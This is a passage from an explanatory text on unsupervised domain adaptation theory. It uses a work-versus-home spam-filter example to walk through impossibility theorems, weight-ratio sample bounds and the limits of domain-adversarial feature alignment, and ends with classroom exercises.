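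The same 1,000 labels also show directly that filter B makes far fewer mistakes on home mail than filter A, which is what the user wanted to know. Estimating λ is more useful for deciding how much weight to give the old work mail when training on both mailboxes, because λ appears in Ben-David and colleagues' bound for that case.

### Bounds without a non-estimable term

In the survey's table of learning bounds, 16 of the 24 rows are marked as having a non-estimable term, and seven are marked as having none. The row for a 2017 bound by McNamara and Balcan appears to have no mark.

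The impossibility theorems explain why such terms are so common. Suppose someone claims that a formula using only labelled work mail and unlabelled home mail gives a valid upper limit on the target error whenever covariate shift holds. In the example with alternating lengths, the formula gives the same limit whether the home mail is spam or legitimate. If the mail is spam, "flag nothing" has a target error of 1, so its limit must be at least 1. The limit for any other classifier must be at least ½. A useful bound therefore needs either a term that depends on the target labels or an assumption that excludes one of the two cases.

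The seven rows without the mark get around this in different ways:

- **Mixtures of sources.** The 2008 bound of Mansour and colleagues assumes that the distribution of target inputs is a weighted average of several source distributions. If the predictor for each source has an error of at most ε there, a suitable combination has an error of at most ε on the target. The combination gives each predictor more influence on inputs that are common in its own source. In Feng and Tian's example with inputs a and b, it uses the first predictor on a and the second on b, and makes no mistakes.
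- **Overlap.** A 2009 bound of Mansour and colleagues, which shares a row with a 2018 extension, allows other targets but depends on the Rényi divergence, a measure based on the ratio of target to source probability.
- **Joint distributions.** A 2012 bound by Zhang and colleagues measures the distance between the distributions of inputs and labels together. Redko and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate this distance without target labels. For a user with unlabelled home mail, the bound is no easier to compute than the 16 marked ones.
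- **Prior knowledge.** Mansour and Schain's 2014 bound requires the user to state in advance how similar the two domains are.
- **Labelled target data.** The other three rows concern methods that adapt an existing source classifier or similarity measure using labelled target examples. The theorems don't apply to them.

In the mailbox example, the overlap assumption makes it possible to bound the target error. In its simplest form, with one source and classification error, the Rényi bound is √(ε_S(h) × D), where D is the ratio of target to source probability, averaged over home mail. The ratio is 0.20/0.95 for business mail and 16 for private mail, so D is about 12.8. Filter A has a source error of 0.034, which gives a bound of about 0.66. Its actual target error is 0.244.

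The calculation uses no home labels, but it assumes covariate shift and overlap. If even a small share of home mail never occurs at work, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This happens in both impossibility constructions, so the Rényi bound doesn't contradict the theorems.

The marks in the table therefore show only whether knowledge of the target appears as a term in the formula or as a condition of the theorem, not whether the bound needs that knowledge. A teacher could ask students to find the relevant assumption for each unmarked row.

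### Are these only worst cases?

A practitioner might object that no real mailbox alternates between spam and legitimate mail every hundred words, and that adaptation often works. Ben-David and colleagues agree with the second point, writing in their introduction that adaptation clearly succeeds in practice, both in machine learning and in the natural learning of animals and humans.

The theorems show that the stated assumptions alone can't guarantee success, since a guarantee would have to cover the strange cases too. A learner may still succeed on a particular task. In the example with alternating lengths, a simple learner that flags nothing is perfect if the home mail is legitimate. If the user says that her filter will work at home because the mailboxes look alike and she labels mail consistently, she may well be right about the filter. But her reasons aren't enough to establish that,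 and if the filter does work, it is because of something she hasn't mentioned.

The word "necessity" in the titles of both theorems can be misleading. A guarantee for every task requires both a small divergence and a small λ, but solving a single task does not, although Redko and colleagues conclude that it does. In the example where reweighting did harm, the filter trained on work mail made no mistakes at home even though half the divergence was 0.9. If the alternating home mail is all spam, a learner that reverses the work labels makes no mistakes even though λ is 5/6.

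Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, presents one kind of extra structure that makes a task safe, from Ge and colleagues. Suppose a model with unknown parameters correctly describes how labels depend on inputs, the parameter values are the same in both domains, and the source data are informative enough to determine them. Then, under certain technical conditions, training on the source alone gives a guarantee for the target. The extra target loss is roughly proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of source examples and I_S and I_T are the source and target Fisher information matrices, which measure how much information an example from each domain gives about the parameters.

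An example is the model y = θx + noise, where the noise has the same normal distribution in both domains. The source inputs are −1 and 1, and the target inputs are −3 and 3. The information is proportional to the average of x², so it is nine times as large in the target. The extra loss is therefore roughly proportional to 9/n, and a source example is worth about a ninth of a target example. The learner succeeds even though the two domains have no inputs in common, because the same straight line applies in both.

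Each impossibility construction violates one of these two conditions. When work emails have 300 words and home emails have 700, the model is correct because some length filter is perfect in both mailboxes, but the work mail doesn't determine the cut-off. When the lengths alternate and all home mail is spam, the work mail determines the cut-off almost completely, but no length filter is right in both mailboxes.

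A different kind of structure suits tasks for which nobody can write down a correct model. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) describes a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each target input the label of the closest source example. The guarantee requires covariate shift and two further assumptions. First, the weight ratio must be above zero, so that the source has some probability in every region where the target does. Second, labels must rarely change between nearby inputs, which means that the boundaries between labels run through regions with little data. Ben-David allows some exceptions because he considers it unrealistically optimistic to assume that nearby inputs always share a label.

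The two assumptions exclude different constructions. If we divide the alternating lengths into ranges of 200 words, each range contains one home length and one work length, so the weight ratio over these ranges is 1. The assumption about nearby labels rules out home mail that is all spam, provided the lengths are close enough for neighbours to count as similar. If work emails have 300 words and home emails have 700, the weight ratio is zero for any region that contains only the home emails. The assumption about nearby labels doesn't help here, because no labelled email is similar to the home emails.

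The user must still decide whether such assumptions are true of her own mail, and she can't determine this from unlabelled data. In 2010 Ben-David and colleagues proposed that a good assumption should have a precise mathematical form, be strong enough to prove a guarantee, and be something an expert in the application can judge. They thought very few assumptions then in use met all three requirements. Two years later, Ben-David still listed as open the question of which assumptions make sense in practice. He considered covariate shift reasonable for tagging parts of speech, but not for every task.

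The user can make such a judgement about email length. She knows that one extra word doesn't turn a legitimate email into spam, so she can reject an alternating pattern of labels without labelling any home emails. But if all her work emails have 300 words, she can't use this knowledge to decide how to label a 700-word email.

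## How much data favourable cases still need

The 2010 impossibility examples depend on home emails that rarely or never occur at work. In 2012, Ben-David and Urner studied a much more favourable case, in which every home email is also fairly common at work. They proved that a learner may still need a sample about as large as the square root of the number of possible inputs.

To measure how well the source covers the target, they use the weight ratio, which is the smallest ratio of source probability to target probability over a chosen collection of regions B:

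C_B(D_S, D_T) = inf D_S(b)/D_T(b), over all regions b in B with D_T(b) > 0.

In the mailbox example from the first section, the ratio is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 for business mail and 0.05/0.80 = 1/16 for private mail. The weight ratio over these two regions is the smaller of the two, 1/16. The strictest version, the pointwise weight ratio, treats each possible input as its own region.

### A trillion possible emails

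Suppose there are 10^12 possible emails, about as many as a filter can distinguish by recording only whether each of 40 words occurs. All of them are equally common in a user's work mail, and she marks half of them as spam. Her home mail is drawn only from the spam half or only from the legitimate half, and every email in that half is equally common there. She labels each email the same way in both mailboxes, and H contains only "flag everything" and "flag nothing".

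One of the two filters classifies every home email correctly. The filters disagree about every email in both mailboxes, so the divergence is zero. Each home email is half as common at work as at home, so the pointwise weight ratio is ½. If the user labelled a single home email, she would know which filter to choose.

Without home labels, she needs far more data. Let s be the number of labelled work emails, t the number of unlabelled home emails and |X| the number of possible inputs. The theorem, as Redko and colleagues give it, covers any ε and δ that add up to less than ½. No learner can guarantee a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

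s + t < √((1 − 2(ε + δ))|X|).

For ε + δ = ¼ and 10^12 inputs, the right-hand side is √(0.5 × 10^12), or about 707,000 emails. A sharper estimate in Urner's doctoral thesis, *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (2013), raises this to about 833,000. One of Ben-David's slides lists the requirement as on the order of the full domain size, which would be a trillion, but the theorem on a later slide has the square root.

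The central bound doesn't help the user here. Both filters get half the work mail wrong and λ is ½, so the upper limit on the target error is 1 for each of them.

### Why the requirement is a square root

The learner can settle the question by finding an email that appears in both samples. If the user marked that email as spam at work, all her home mail is spam.

Urner shows that the learner needs repeated emails by turning the task into a puzzle with three piles of emails. The first pile comes from the spam half, the second, of the same size, from the legitimate half, and the third from one of these two halves. The learner must decide which one. If no email occurs twice, the learner can only guess, because nothing connects the third pile to either of the others.

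Repeats are rare in a small collection of emails, just as shared birthdays are rare in a small group of people. A collection of k emails contains about k²/2 pairs, and the two emails in a pair are identical with probability at most 2/|X|, because each half contains |X|/2 emails. The chance of any repeat is therefore at most about k²/|X|. Without a repeat, the learner misclassifies a home email half the time, so its average error is at least ½(1 − k²/|X|). A learner that meets the guarantee has an average error of at most ε + δ, so k² must be at least (1 − 2(ε + δ))|X|. This gives the theorem's formula, apart from one extra email, the one being classified.

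The argument also suggests how much data would be enough in this example. The chance that the two samples share no email is about e^(−st/|X|). With 833,000 labelled work emails and 833,000 unlabelled home emails, the learner finds a match about half the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the right filter about three times in four. Only the product of s and t matters, so 1,000 labelled work emails and 693 million unlabelled home emails would work equally well. Unlabelled home emails can therefore replace labelled work emails, but the total rises from 1.7 million emails to almost 700 million.

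The theorem also limits what reweighting can do. If the user knew the correct weights, which are 2 for emails that occur at home and 0 for the rest, she could choose the right filter from a single work email with weight 2, so the difficulty lies entirely in estimating the weights. Urner uses this to explain why the theorem doesn't contradict the more encouraging results of Cortes and colleagues on reweighting. Their guarantee applies when the weights are known, and their analysis of estimating weights assumes that every labelled source example also appears in the unlabelled target sample.

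### Labels that change only gradually

The user could try to avoid the problem by assuming that similar emails have the same label. Suppose each email has d numerical features, scaled between 0 and 1. A labelling function is L-Lipschitz if the labels of two emails differ by at most L times the distance between them. Emails with different labels must then be at least 1/L apart.

Ben-David and Urner prove a lower bound for this case too. A grid with spacing 1/L has (L + 1)^d points, all at least 1/L apart, so the user can label them in any way without violating the assumption. The construction with two halves works on this grid as before, and the combined sample must contain at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ))(L + 1)^d) emails. The table uses L = 9 and ε + δ = ¼.

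| Features | Grid points | Emails needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 million | 708 |
| 12 | 10^12 | about 707,000 |
| 20 | 10^20 | about 7.1 billion |

Each additional feature multiplies the amount of data needed by about 3.2. This is again a worst case, in which mail is spread over the whole grid. Real mail may occupy only a small part of it, which would leave fewer relevant grid points.

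### When labelled work mail is enough

If covariate shift holds and the pointwise weight ratio is C, every classifier's target error is at most its source error divided by C, because no set of misclassified emails can be more than 1/C times as common at home as at work. For filter B, this bounds the home error at 16 × 0.0405 = 0.648, although the actual home error is 0.048. The inequality is more useful when H contains a perfect filter for work mail. With enough labelled work mail, the user can then make the source error, and therefore the home error, as small as she likes without any home mail.

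In the closing discussion of the thesis's domain adaptation chapter, Urner states this inequality with the weight ratio over regions where two classifiers in H disagree. The inequality can fail in that form. For example, the ratio is 1 in the trillion-email example, but if all the home mail is spam, "flag nothing" has a source error of ½ and a target error of 1.

A positive pointwise ratio is a strong assumption. Urner points out that some technical terms in legal documents will never appear in a news article, and that no finite sample can verify the assumption. The ratio over larger regions is easier to check. If the collection of regions has finite VC dimension, large enough unlabelled samples from both domains give every region's probability to within a margin r. A region with 4% of the sampled work mail and 20% of the sampled home mail then has a true ratio of at least (0.04 − r)/(0.20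 + r), or about 0.14 for r = 0.01. Urner's formula requires about 9.4 million emails from each mailbox to achieve that margin for all rectangles in two dimensions with 95% confidence. Even then, the user learns little about regions that contain only a tiny share of her home mail.

The nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the closest work email, needs a bounded ratio only over boxes. Divide the space into boxes of side γ. The method can go wrong on a home email in two ways: its box may contain no work email, or the closest work email may lie within a box's diagonal and have the opposite label. Urner's bound on the average target error for m labelled work emails has one term for each:

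φ(γ√d) + 1/(γ^d m e C).

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, C is the weight ratio over the boxes, and φ(γ√d) is an upper bound on the share of home mail within one box diagonal of an email with a different label. The second term bounds the loss from boxes that contain no example. If a box contains a share p of work mail, the average share lost this way is p(1 − p)^m, which is at most 1/(me). Summing over the 1/γ^d boxes bounds the total share of work mail lost, and dividing by C converts this into a bound for home mail.

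With two features, boxes of side 0.05 and C = 1/16, about 47,000 labelled work emails bring the second term down to 0.05. With labelled home emails, C would be 1 and 2,900 would be enough. The shift therefore multiplies the labelled data needed by 16, which may be acceptable when old work mail is plentiful. With ten features, however, the same guarantee would take about 10^15 work emails.

If the user sometimes gives the same email different labels, the guarantee is weaker. Even with unlimited data, it only limits nearest neighbour's target error to about twice the lowest possible error, plus the term for nearby emails with different labels.

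### Using home mail to discard work mail

Nearest neighbour makes no use of unlabelled home mail. Ben-David and Urner also give an algorithm that does, so that the learner needs fewer labelled work emails:

1. Divide the space into boxes of side γ/√d, so that any two emails in a box are at most γ apart.
2. Discard every work email in a box that contains no home email.
3. Choose the filter in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the remaining work mail.

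The guarantee requires covariate shift and a filter in H that makes no mistakes on the user's home mail. Neither that filter's output nor the user's labels may change within a distance γ of that mail. The weight ratio must also be positive over every intersection of a box with a region where two filters in H disagree.

Under these assumptions, a box that contains home mail has only one label, and the perfect home filter assigns that label. This filter therefore makes no mistakes on the remaining work mail, even if it does badly on the mail the algorithm discards. With enough labelled work mail, any filter with a high home error makes at least one mistake on the remaining emails, so the algorithm rejects it.

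The number of labelled work emails needed depends on the VC dimension of H, the weight ratio and the required accuracy, but no longer on the number of boxes. The unlabelled home sample must still include emails from all the boxes that matter. Urner's formula for its size is 2N ln(3N/δ)/ε, where N is the number of boxes. For 400 boxes and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 161,000 home emails. With ten features and boxes of the same side length, it is more than 10^16 emails.

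For a finite set of inputs, the algorithm discards every work email that doesn't also occur in the home sample, and N becomes |X|. With 10^12 possible emails and ε = δ = 1/8, the formula gives about 490 trillion home emails. The amount of data known to be enough for this algorithm grows slightly faster than |X|, while the lower bound on what a learner must have grows only with the square root of |X|. This leaves a wide gap, although Ben-David and Urner describe their upper bounds as almost matching the lower bounds.

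### When the filter must have a particular form

A company may want a filter that is fast or easy to explain, such as one that compares a weighted sum of features with a cut-off. The learners discussed so far could return any classifier, but in proper learning the learner must return one from H. Urner shows that this requirement can make target data necessary.

The example has three points on a line, and H consists of half-spaces. On a line, a half-space is a filter that flags everything on one side of a cut-off. Suppose a third of work emails have 100 words, a third have 500 and a third have 900. The user marks the shortest and longest emails as spam and the 500-word ones as legitimate. No cut-off classifies all three lengths correctly.

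At home, the user receives emails of either 100 and 500 words or 500 and 900 words, with the two lengths equally common. For each pair, some filter in H is perfect but misclassifies the missing length. A learner that ignores home mail must return a filter that gets at least one length wrong, so its home error is at least ½ for one of the two pairs. More work mail doesn't help, even though covariate shift holds and the pointwise weight ratio is ⅔. But one home email of 100 or 900 words is enough to choose the correct filter, and ten random home emails will include such an email with probability above 99.9%.

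Nearest neighbour has no difficulty with this example, since it can remember the label of each length. Urner's remedy for proper learning uses this in two stages:

1. Train any classifier that does well on the target, such as nearest neighbour, without requiring it to belong to H.
2. Use it to label a fresh sample of home emails, and train a filter from H on them.

The lengths in the second stage's data occur in the same proportions as at home, so this stage produces the right cut-off. If the first classifier gets 2% of home mail wrong, each filter's error measured against that classifier's labels is within 2 percentage points of its true home error. The final filter can therefore be worse than the best one in H by at most 4 percentage points, plus the second stage's sampling error.

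Urner reports that the same two-stage idea reduced the number of labels needed to train linear classifiers on the MNIST digits. The labelled and unlabelled data came from the same distribution, so the result is stronger evidence for the second stage than for the first stage working after a shift.

### Before collecting more unlabelled mail

The user should first check how much of her home mail falls in boxes with no labelled work email. If 30% does, collecting more home mail will only measure that share more precisely, and she needs labelled examples from those boxes instead. If most boxes contain work mail but she has few home emails, more home mail can help, provided her method uses it. The number of boxes gives a rough idea of how much she will need.

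She can also partly test the box method's assumptions. If they all hold, some filter in H makes no mistakes on the work mail that remains after step 2, so if every filter makes mistakes there, at least one assumption is false. Finding a filter that makes no mistakes doesn't confirm the assumptions, because the user may label the same kinds of email differently at home.

*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) offers another way to judge the samples already collected. It uses a probability distribution over the tasks the learner might face, rather than the worst case, and derives a lower bound on the error from how uncertain the labels of the sampled target inputs remain after the learner has seen the data. In the trillion-email example, if the samples contain no repeats and both cases were equally likely at the start, every home email is still about as likely to be spam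 as legitimate. The calculation depends on the initial probabilities, which the user would have to justify from what she knows about her mail.

She should also check whether labelling a few home emails would take less work than collecting more unlabelled ones. In the trillion-email example, one labelled email helps her more than half a million unlabelled ones.

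## Why making features look alike can fail

Instead of reweighting or discarding work mail, a user with unlabelled home mail can change the features her filter uses. If the new features have the same distribution in both mailboxes, the divergence term in the central bound is zero. A filter that does well on work mail can still do badly on home mail, because the bound also includes the joint error λ. The argument behind many neural-network methods ignores λ.

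### How domain-adversarial training works

The best-known of these methods comes from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, by Ganin and colleagues. Their network, called a DANN, has three parts. A feature extractor turns each email into a list of numbers. From these numbers, a label predictor decides whether the email is spam, and a domain classifier guesses which mailbox it came from. Training repeats four steps:

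1. Compute the features of a batch of emails, half of them labelled work emails and half unlabelled home emails.
2. Adjust the label predictor to reduce its loss on the work emails.
3. Adjust the domain classifier to reduce its loss on all the emails.
4. Adjust the feature extractor to reduce the label predictor's loss and increase the domain classifier's loss.

For step 4, Ganin and colleagues put a "gradient reversal layer" in front of the domain classifier. It passes the features through unchanged and reverses the sign of the gradient on the way back, so standard training software can carry out all the updates together.

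The training objective is

E = L_label − w(L_work + L_home),

where L_label is the average label loss on work mail, and L_work and L_home are the domain classifier's average losses on the two mailboxes. The feature extractor and label predictor minimise E, while the domain classifier maximises it. The weight w, which the paper calls λ, has nothing to do with the joint error.

A domain classifier that can only guess has a logarithmic loss of about 0.69 on each mailbox, or 1.39 in total. If w = 1, features that completely reveal the mailbox and give a label loss of 0.10 have E = 0.10, while features that completely hide it and give a label loss of 0.30 have E = 0.30 − 1.39 = −1.09. Training therefore selects the features that hide the mailbox.

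E has terms that stand in for the source error and the divergence, but none for the joint error, which depends on home labels. Ganin and colleagues include the joint error as β in their statement of the bound, and write that the target error can be low only if β is low. But a few lines later they conclude that a classifier with a low source error will perform well on the target if the features make the domains indistinguishable. This follows only if β is also small on those features.

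Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, show that the argument has a gap whichever hypothesis class H one uses. If H contains every network that training could produce, λ is fixed, but aligning one network's features doesn't lower the divergence, because the divergence is a maximum over all pairs of networks in H. If H contains only the classifiers that use the final features, alignment can lower the divergence, but λ may rise because H is smaller.

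Another problem is that Ganin and colleagues quote the 2006 theorem, whose divergence compares single classifiers instead of pairs. The example of the "prize" and "winner" filters shows that this theorem is false. Ganin and colleagues advise making the domain classifier at least as flexible as the label predictor, but under the corrected theorem it may need to be more flexible than that.

### A perfect match that reverses the labels

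Giving every email the same features hides which mailbox it came from, but then no filter can do well even on work mail. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a more instructive example, in which each input is a single number x and the feature z is x shifted by 1.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Uniform on [−1, 0] | Uniform on [1, 2] |
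| Inputs with label 1 | x > −½ | x < 3/2 |
| Feature | z = x + 1 | z = x − 1 |
| Features with label 1 | z > ½ | z < ½ |

On the original inputs, the classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either domain. After the shift, both domains are uniform on [0, 1], so no domain classifier can do better than chance, but the two domains have opposite labels. For example, the source input −0.3 and the target input 1.7 both become 0.7, with labels 1 and 0. As with the two users who disagreed about every email, any classifier's source and target errors now add up to 1, so a classifier that makes no mistakes on the source gets every target input wrong.

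A feature extractor could instead reflect each target input x to 2 − x. The target features would still be uniform on [0, 1], but the label would now be 1 exactly when z > ½ in both domains. The table compares the sets of features, using a classifier with no source error for each. For the original inputs, this is the perfect classifier above, and H is the set of classifiers that output 1 on a single interval.

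| Features | Source error | Half the divergence | λ | Upper limit on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shifted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mirrored | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shifted and mirrored features give the same value of E, so the training objective does not favour the mirrored ones. With the shift, half the divergence falls from 1 to 0 but λ rises from 0 to 1, so the upper limit stays the same.

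Zhao and colleagues also propose a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the two labelling functions, and they use this example to argue that it can be tighter. They give the difference as ½ on the original inputs, and λ as 1 for classifiers that output 0 on one interval and 1 elsewhere. But λ is ½ for those classifiers, because the one that outputs 0 from −1 to −½ labels all of the source and half of the target correctly. Both values are ½, so the example doesn't show that their bound is tighter.

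The difference of ½ also depends on an arbitrary choice. The paper defines the source labelling function as 1 for every input above −½, including the target inputs, which never occur in the source. We could equally well define both labelling functions to match the perfect classifier everywhere, which would make the difference zero. After the shift, both domains cover [0, 1], so there is no such choice and the difference is 1.

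### When spam is more common in one mailbox

Suppose 10% of work mail and 50% of home mail is spam. If the features have the same distribution in both mailboxes, any filter that uses them flags the same share q of each. Its error in a mailbox is at least the difference between the share it flags and the share that is spam, so the two errors add up to at least |q − 0.10| + |q − 0.50|, which is never less than 0.40. If the filter gets 2% of work mail wrong, it gets at least 38% of home mail wrong.

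Spam is more common in one of the two mailboxes, so features that identify spam perfectly can't have the same distribution in both. A filter that uses unaligned features could be perfect in both mailboxes.

Zhao and colleagues state their lower bound in terms of the Jensen-Shannon distance d_JS, which measures how different two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½(d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))².

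Here d_JS(labels) compares the proportions of spam in the two domains and d_JS(features) compares the distributions of the features. The inequality applies when the first distance is at least as large as the second. The proof has three parts:

- Applying the same classifier to two feature distributions can't make them more different, so the distance between the predicted labels is at most the distance between the features.
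- In each domain, the distance between the true and predicted label proportions is at most the square root of the classifier's error.
- By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two true proportions is at most the sum of these three distances.

With aligned features and spam rates of 10% and 50%, d_JS(labels) is about 0.383, so the errors add up to at least ½ × 0.383² ≈ 0.073. The direct argument gives a much stronger lower bound of 0.40. It uses an inequality that Zhao and colleagues prove in their appendix and then convert to Jensen-Shannon distances. The argument also works when alignment is imperfect. If no event's probability differs by more than 0.10 between the two feature distributions, the errors still add up to at least 0.30.

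Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the sum of the source and target errors. This doesn't establish their conclusion that when the label proportions differ substantially, aligning the features and reducing the source error "will only increase the target error". For example, a filter that gets 60% of home mail wrong before alignment could still improve to 40%. Equal label proportions don't guarantee success either. In the reversed-label example, half of each domain has label 1, so the lower bound is zero, yet the errors add up to 1.

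### Lost information and overlap

Suppose an email is spam exactly when it has many links. At work, spam is short and legitimate mail is long, while at home the reverse is true. Half the mail in each mailbox is spam. This example is adapted from Johansson and colleagues, who name the same feature in their printed text as both the one that works and the one that fails.

Suppose a spam filter uses only one feature of each email, either its number of links or its length. Either feature has the same distribution in the work and home mailboxes, and either is enough to classify work email perfectly. The links filter also classifies home email perfectly, but the length filter gets every home email wrong, because short emails are spam at work and legitimate at home. For the same reason, covariate shift fails when the filter uses only length, although it holds when the filter uses both features.

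Johansson and colleagues give a bound that makes the cost of lost information explicit. For classification error, it adds three terms:

- **Reweighted source error.** Each work email gets the covariate-shift weight if its features are common enough at work, meaning that their source probability is at least a chosen threshold. Otherwise its weight is 1.
- **Lack of support.** This is the total amount by which the target probability exceeds the source probability, counting only features below the threshold.
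- **Information loss.** This is the extra error that arises because emails with the same features have different label probabilities at home than at work.

The user can estimate the first two terms without home labels, but not the third. For the length filter, the first two are zero and the third is 1.

If covariate shift holds and no two emails have the same features, no information is lost and the third term is zero. But such features can't make domains overlap if they didn't already. Features that are the same for different emails can create overlap, but those emails may include both spam and legitimate mail.

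When the domains already overlap, alignment may be unnecessary. Filter A from the first section is an example, with business or private as the only feature and no information loss. If the threshold is 0.02, work mail covers both kinds of email and the bound is 0.244, which equals A's home error. If the threshold is 0.10, private email no longer counts as covered, because it makes up only 5% of work mail, and the bound rises to 0.004 + 0.015 + 0.75 = 0.769. A low threshold gives a tighter bound here but allows larger weights, which make the estimate from a finite sample less reliable.

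### Experiments in which alignment helped or hurt

Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on the Amazon product reviews that Blitzer and colleagues used, with 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews for each of twelve pairs of products. They also tried it with features from marginalized stacked denoising autoencoders (mSDA), a method that learns to reconstruct reviews from corrupted copies. The table gives the average accuracy over the twelve pairs.

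| Features | Ordinary network | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Original words and word pairs | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| mSDA | 80.3% | 81.3% |

On the original features, DANN was better than the ordinary network for nine pairs, worse for two and equal for one. The mSDA features helped far more, even though they made the two kinds of review easier to tell apart. This is consistent with the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, because better features can lower the source error and λ by more than they raise the divergence. Ganin and colleagues, however, comment that the result seems to contradict the theory.

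Alignment has had larger effects on images. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results in which networks trained on MNIST digits and tested on MNIST-M reached accuracies of over 55% with source data alone, over 80% with unlabelled target images, and over 95% with target labels. In their own experiments, they removed some digits from the target but kept all ten in the source.

When the target was also MNIST, the source covered every kind of target image, so training on the source alone should have worked well. Yet DANN did steadily worse as more digits were removed from the target, as the label-proportion argument predicts. If all ten digits are equally common in the source and the target lacks 0, 1 and 2, a network with perfectly aligned features and no source errors must mislabel 30% of target images as 0, 1 or 2.

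With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when few digits were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than a network trained on the source alone. Johansson and colleagues also kept DANN's features and retrained only the prediction layer on target labels. This worked almost as well as training the whole network on target labels. The features therefore still contained most of the information needed, but the prediction layer trained on the source was wrong for the target.

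Training for longer can also lower target accuracy. Zhao and colleagues ran DANN on four source-target pairs drawn from MNIST and USPS, which contain handwritten digits, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. In each case, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined. Accuracy on the source training data kept improving, so a user without target labels would not have seen the decline. They attribute the decline to differing label proportions, but the three collections differ in other ways, so these runs don't isolate the cause.

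More recent results are also mixed. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) reports average accuracies over twelve tasks of 63.1% for DANN and, for three other adaptation methods, 65.6% (DSAN), 66.6% (BNM) and 72.4% (SRT-S). DANN scored 5.5 points higher in these runs than in what appear to be earlier published results, and SRT-S scored 13.0 points lower, so the size of a method's advantage depends heavily on how it is run. Measuring what alignment itself contributes would require comparing each method with the same network trained only on the source data.

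*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) aligned several source domains class by class on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and varied the alignment weight from 0 to 10. As the weight increased, the differences between the sources shrank steadily. Accuracy on the target domain peaked at a moderate weight and collapsed at 10, where a classifier could barely tell the sources apart.

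In *MASH-Bench* (2026), by contrast, DANN did better than the alternatives. The task was to classify the risk of mass shootings in data from a collection left out of training. On one collection, the unadapted classifier and two other adaptation methods found none of the highest-risk cases, while DANN found 28% of them on average.

Object detection adds a difficulty because a detector must predict where an object is as well as what it is. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that alignment compares feature values, not the position or size of the boxes drawn around objects. Features can therefore match across domains while the boxes get worse.

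### What would restore a guarantee

Defenders of alignment can reply that these counterexamples violate assumptions that may hold in practice. The most direct assumption is that emails with the same features have the same label probabilities in both mailboxes. The bound of Zhao and colleagues, applied to the features, then contains only the source error and a divergence, so aligning the features without raising the source error lowers the bound on the target error. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) presents a similar bound, the source loss plus the distance between the feature distributions. Without an assumption about the labels, the reversed-label example would refute such a bound, because both terms are zero and the target error is 1.

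Another option is to match the features separately for each class. Suppose spam has the same feature distribution in both mailboxes, and so does legitimate mail. Then a filter that misses 5% of spam and flags 1% of legitimate mail at work will have the same rates at home. If 10% of work mail and 50% of home mail is spam, its overall error rate is 1.4% at work and 3% at home. The user can find the home spam rate p without labels for the home mail. If the filter flags 48% of home mail, then 0.95p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.48, so p = 0.5.

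However, matching home mail class by class requires home labels or guesses at them. Many methods could use the filter's own predictions as guesses, but this can make a wrong match look right. In the reversed-label example, a classifier trained on the source would give every target input the wrong label, so each class would appear to match perfectly.

Two changes to the objective follow from the bound of Johansson and colleagues. The first adds a penalty when the original input can't be reconstructed from the features, which discourages the network from discarding information. The second penalises differences between the domains only where the source has much less probability than the target, so the distributions aren't forced to match when the source already covers the target. The information loss remains unknown in both cases, so these changes make failure less likely but don't provide a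 guarantee on their own.

With several labelled sources, the learner can compare how the labels depend on the features in each. *Moment Alignment* (2025) uses derivatives of the loss in each source, including gradients and Hessians (second derivatives), to bound how well a classifier transfers. The theorem assumes that the target is a mixture of the sources and that the loss is strongly convex in the parameters of the final classifier. The mixture assumption rules out reversed labels in the target unless they occur in one of the sources.

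*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) makes assumptions about how the data arise. It defines a class of shifts in which part of the input is stably related to the label while other parts have misleading associations with it, as length does in the spam example. It then derives conditions under which each of several alignment methods finds the stable part. A user who knows why the two mailboxes differ can use such conditions to choose a method, but can't learn why they differ from the fact that their unlabelled feature distributions match.

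### Correcting the inference in class

Students often infer from the central bound that a lower divergence means a lower target error. Teachers can expose this mistake by writing λ_g instead of λ whenever the features g can change, to show that λ depends on them. Reducing the divergence lowers the bound only if the sum of the source error and λ_g rises by less than half the drop in divergence. Even then, the target error may not fall, because the bound only limits how large it can be.

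The three-row table for Zhao and colleagues' example makes a good exercise if the teacher leaves the λ column blank. Students can find the shifted features, check that the domain classifier does no better than chance and predict a low target error before they calculate λ. Teachers can use the mSDA results to illustrate the opposite case, in which the estimated divergence rises and accuracy improves.

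Another exercise can start from a demonstration by Ganin and colleagues. Their source data form two interlocking crescents, one for each label, and the target is the same pattern rotated by 35°. DANN classifies all the target points correctly. Students can then work out what happens if the pattern is rotated by 180° about its centre instead. Each crescent lands on the other, so the unlabelled target looks exactly like the source, but a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target point wrong.

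Finally, the teacher can reveal one target label in Zhao and colleagues' example, such as label 1 for x = 1.2. The shifted features map this input to 0.2, where a classifier trained on the source outputs 0, while the mirrored features map it to 0.8, where the classifier correctly outputs 1. This one label is enough to choose between the two sets of features, which no amount of unlabelled data could do.

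## Checking target performance with labels, assumptions or tests

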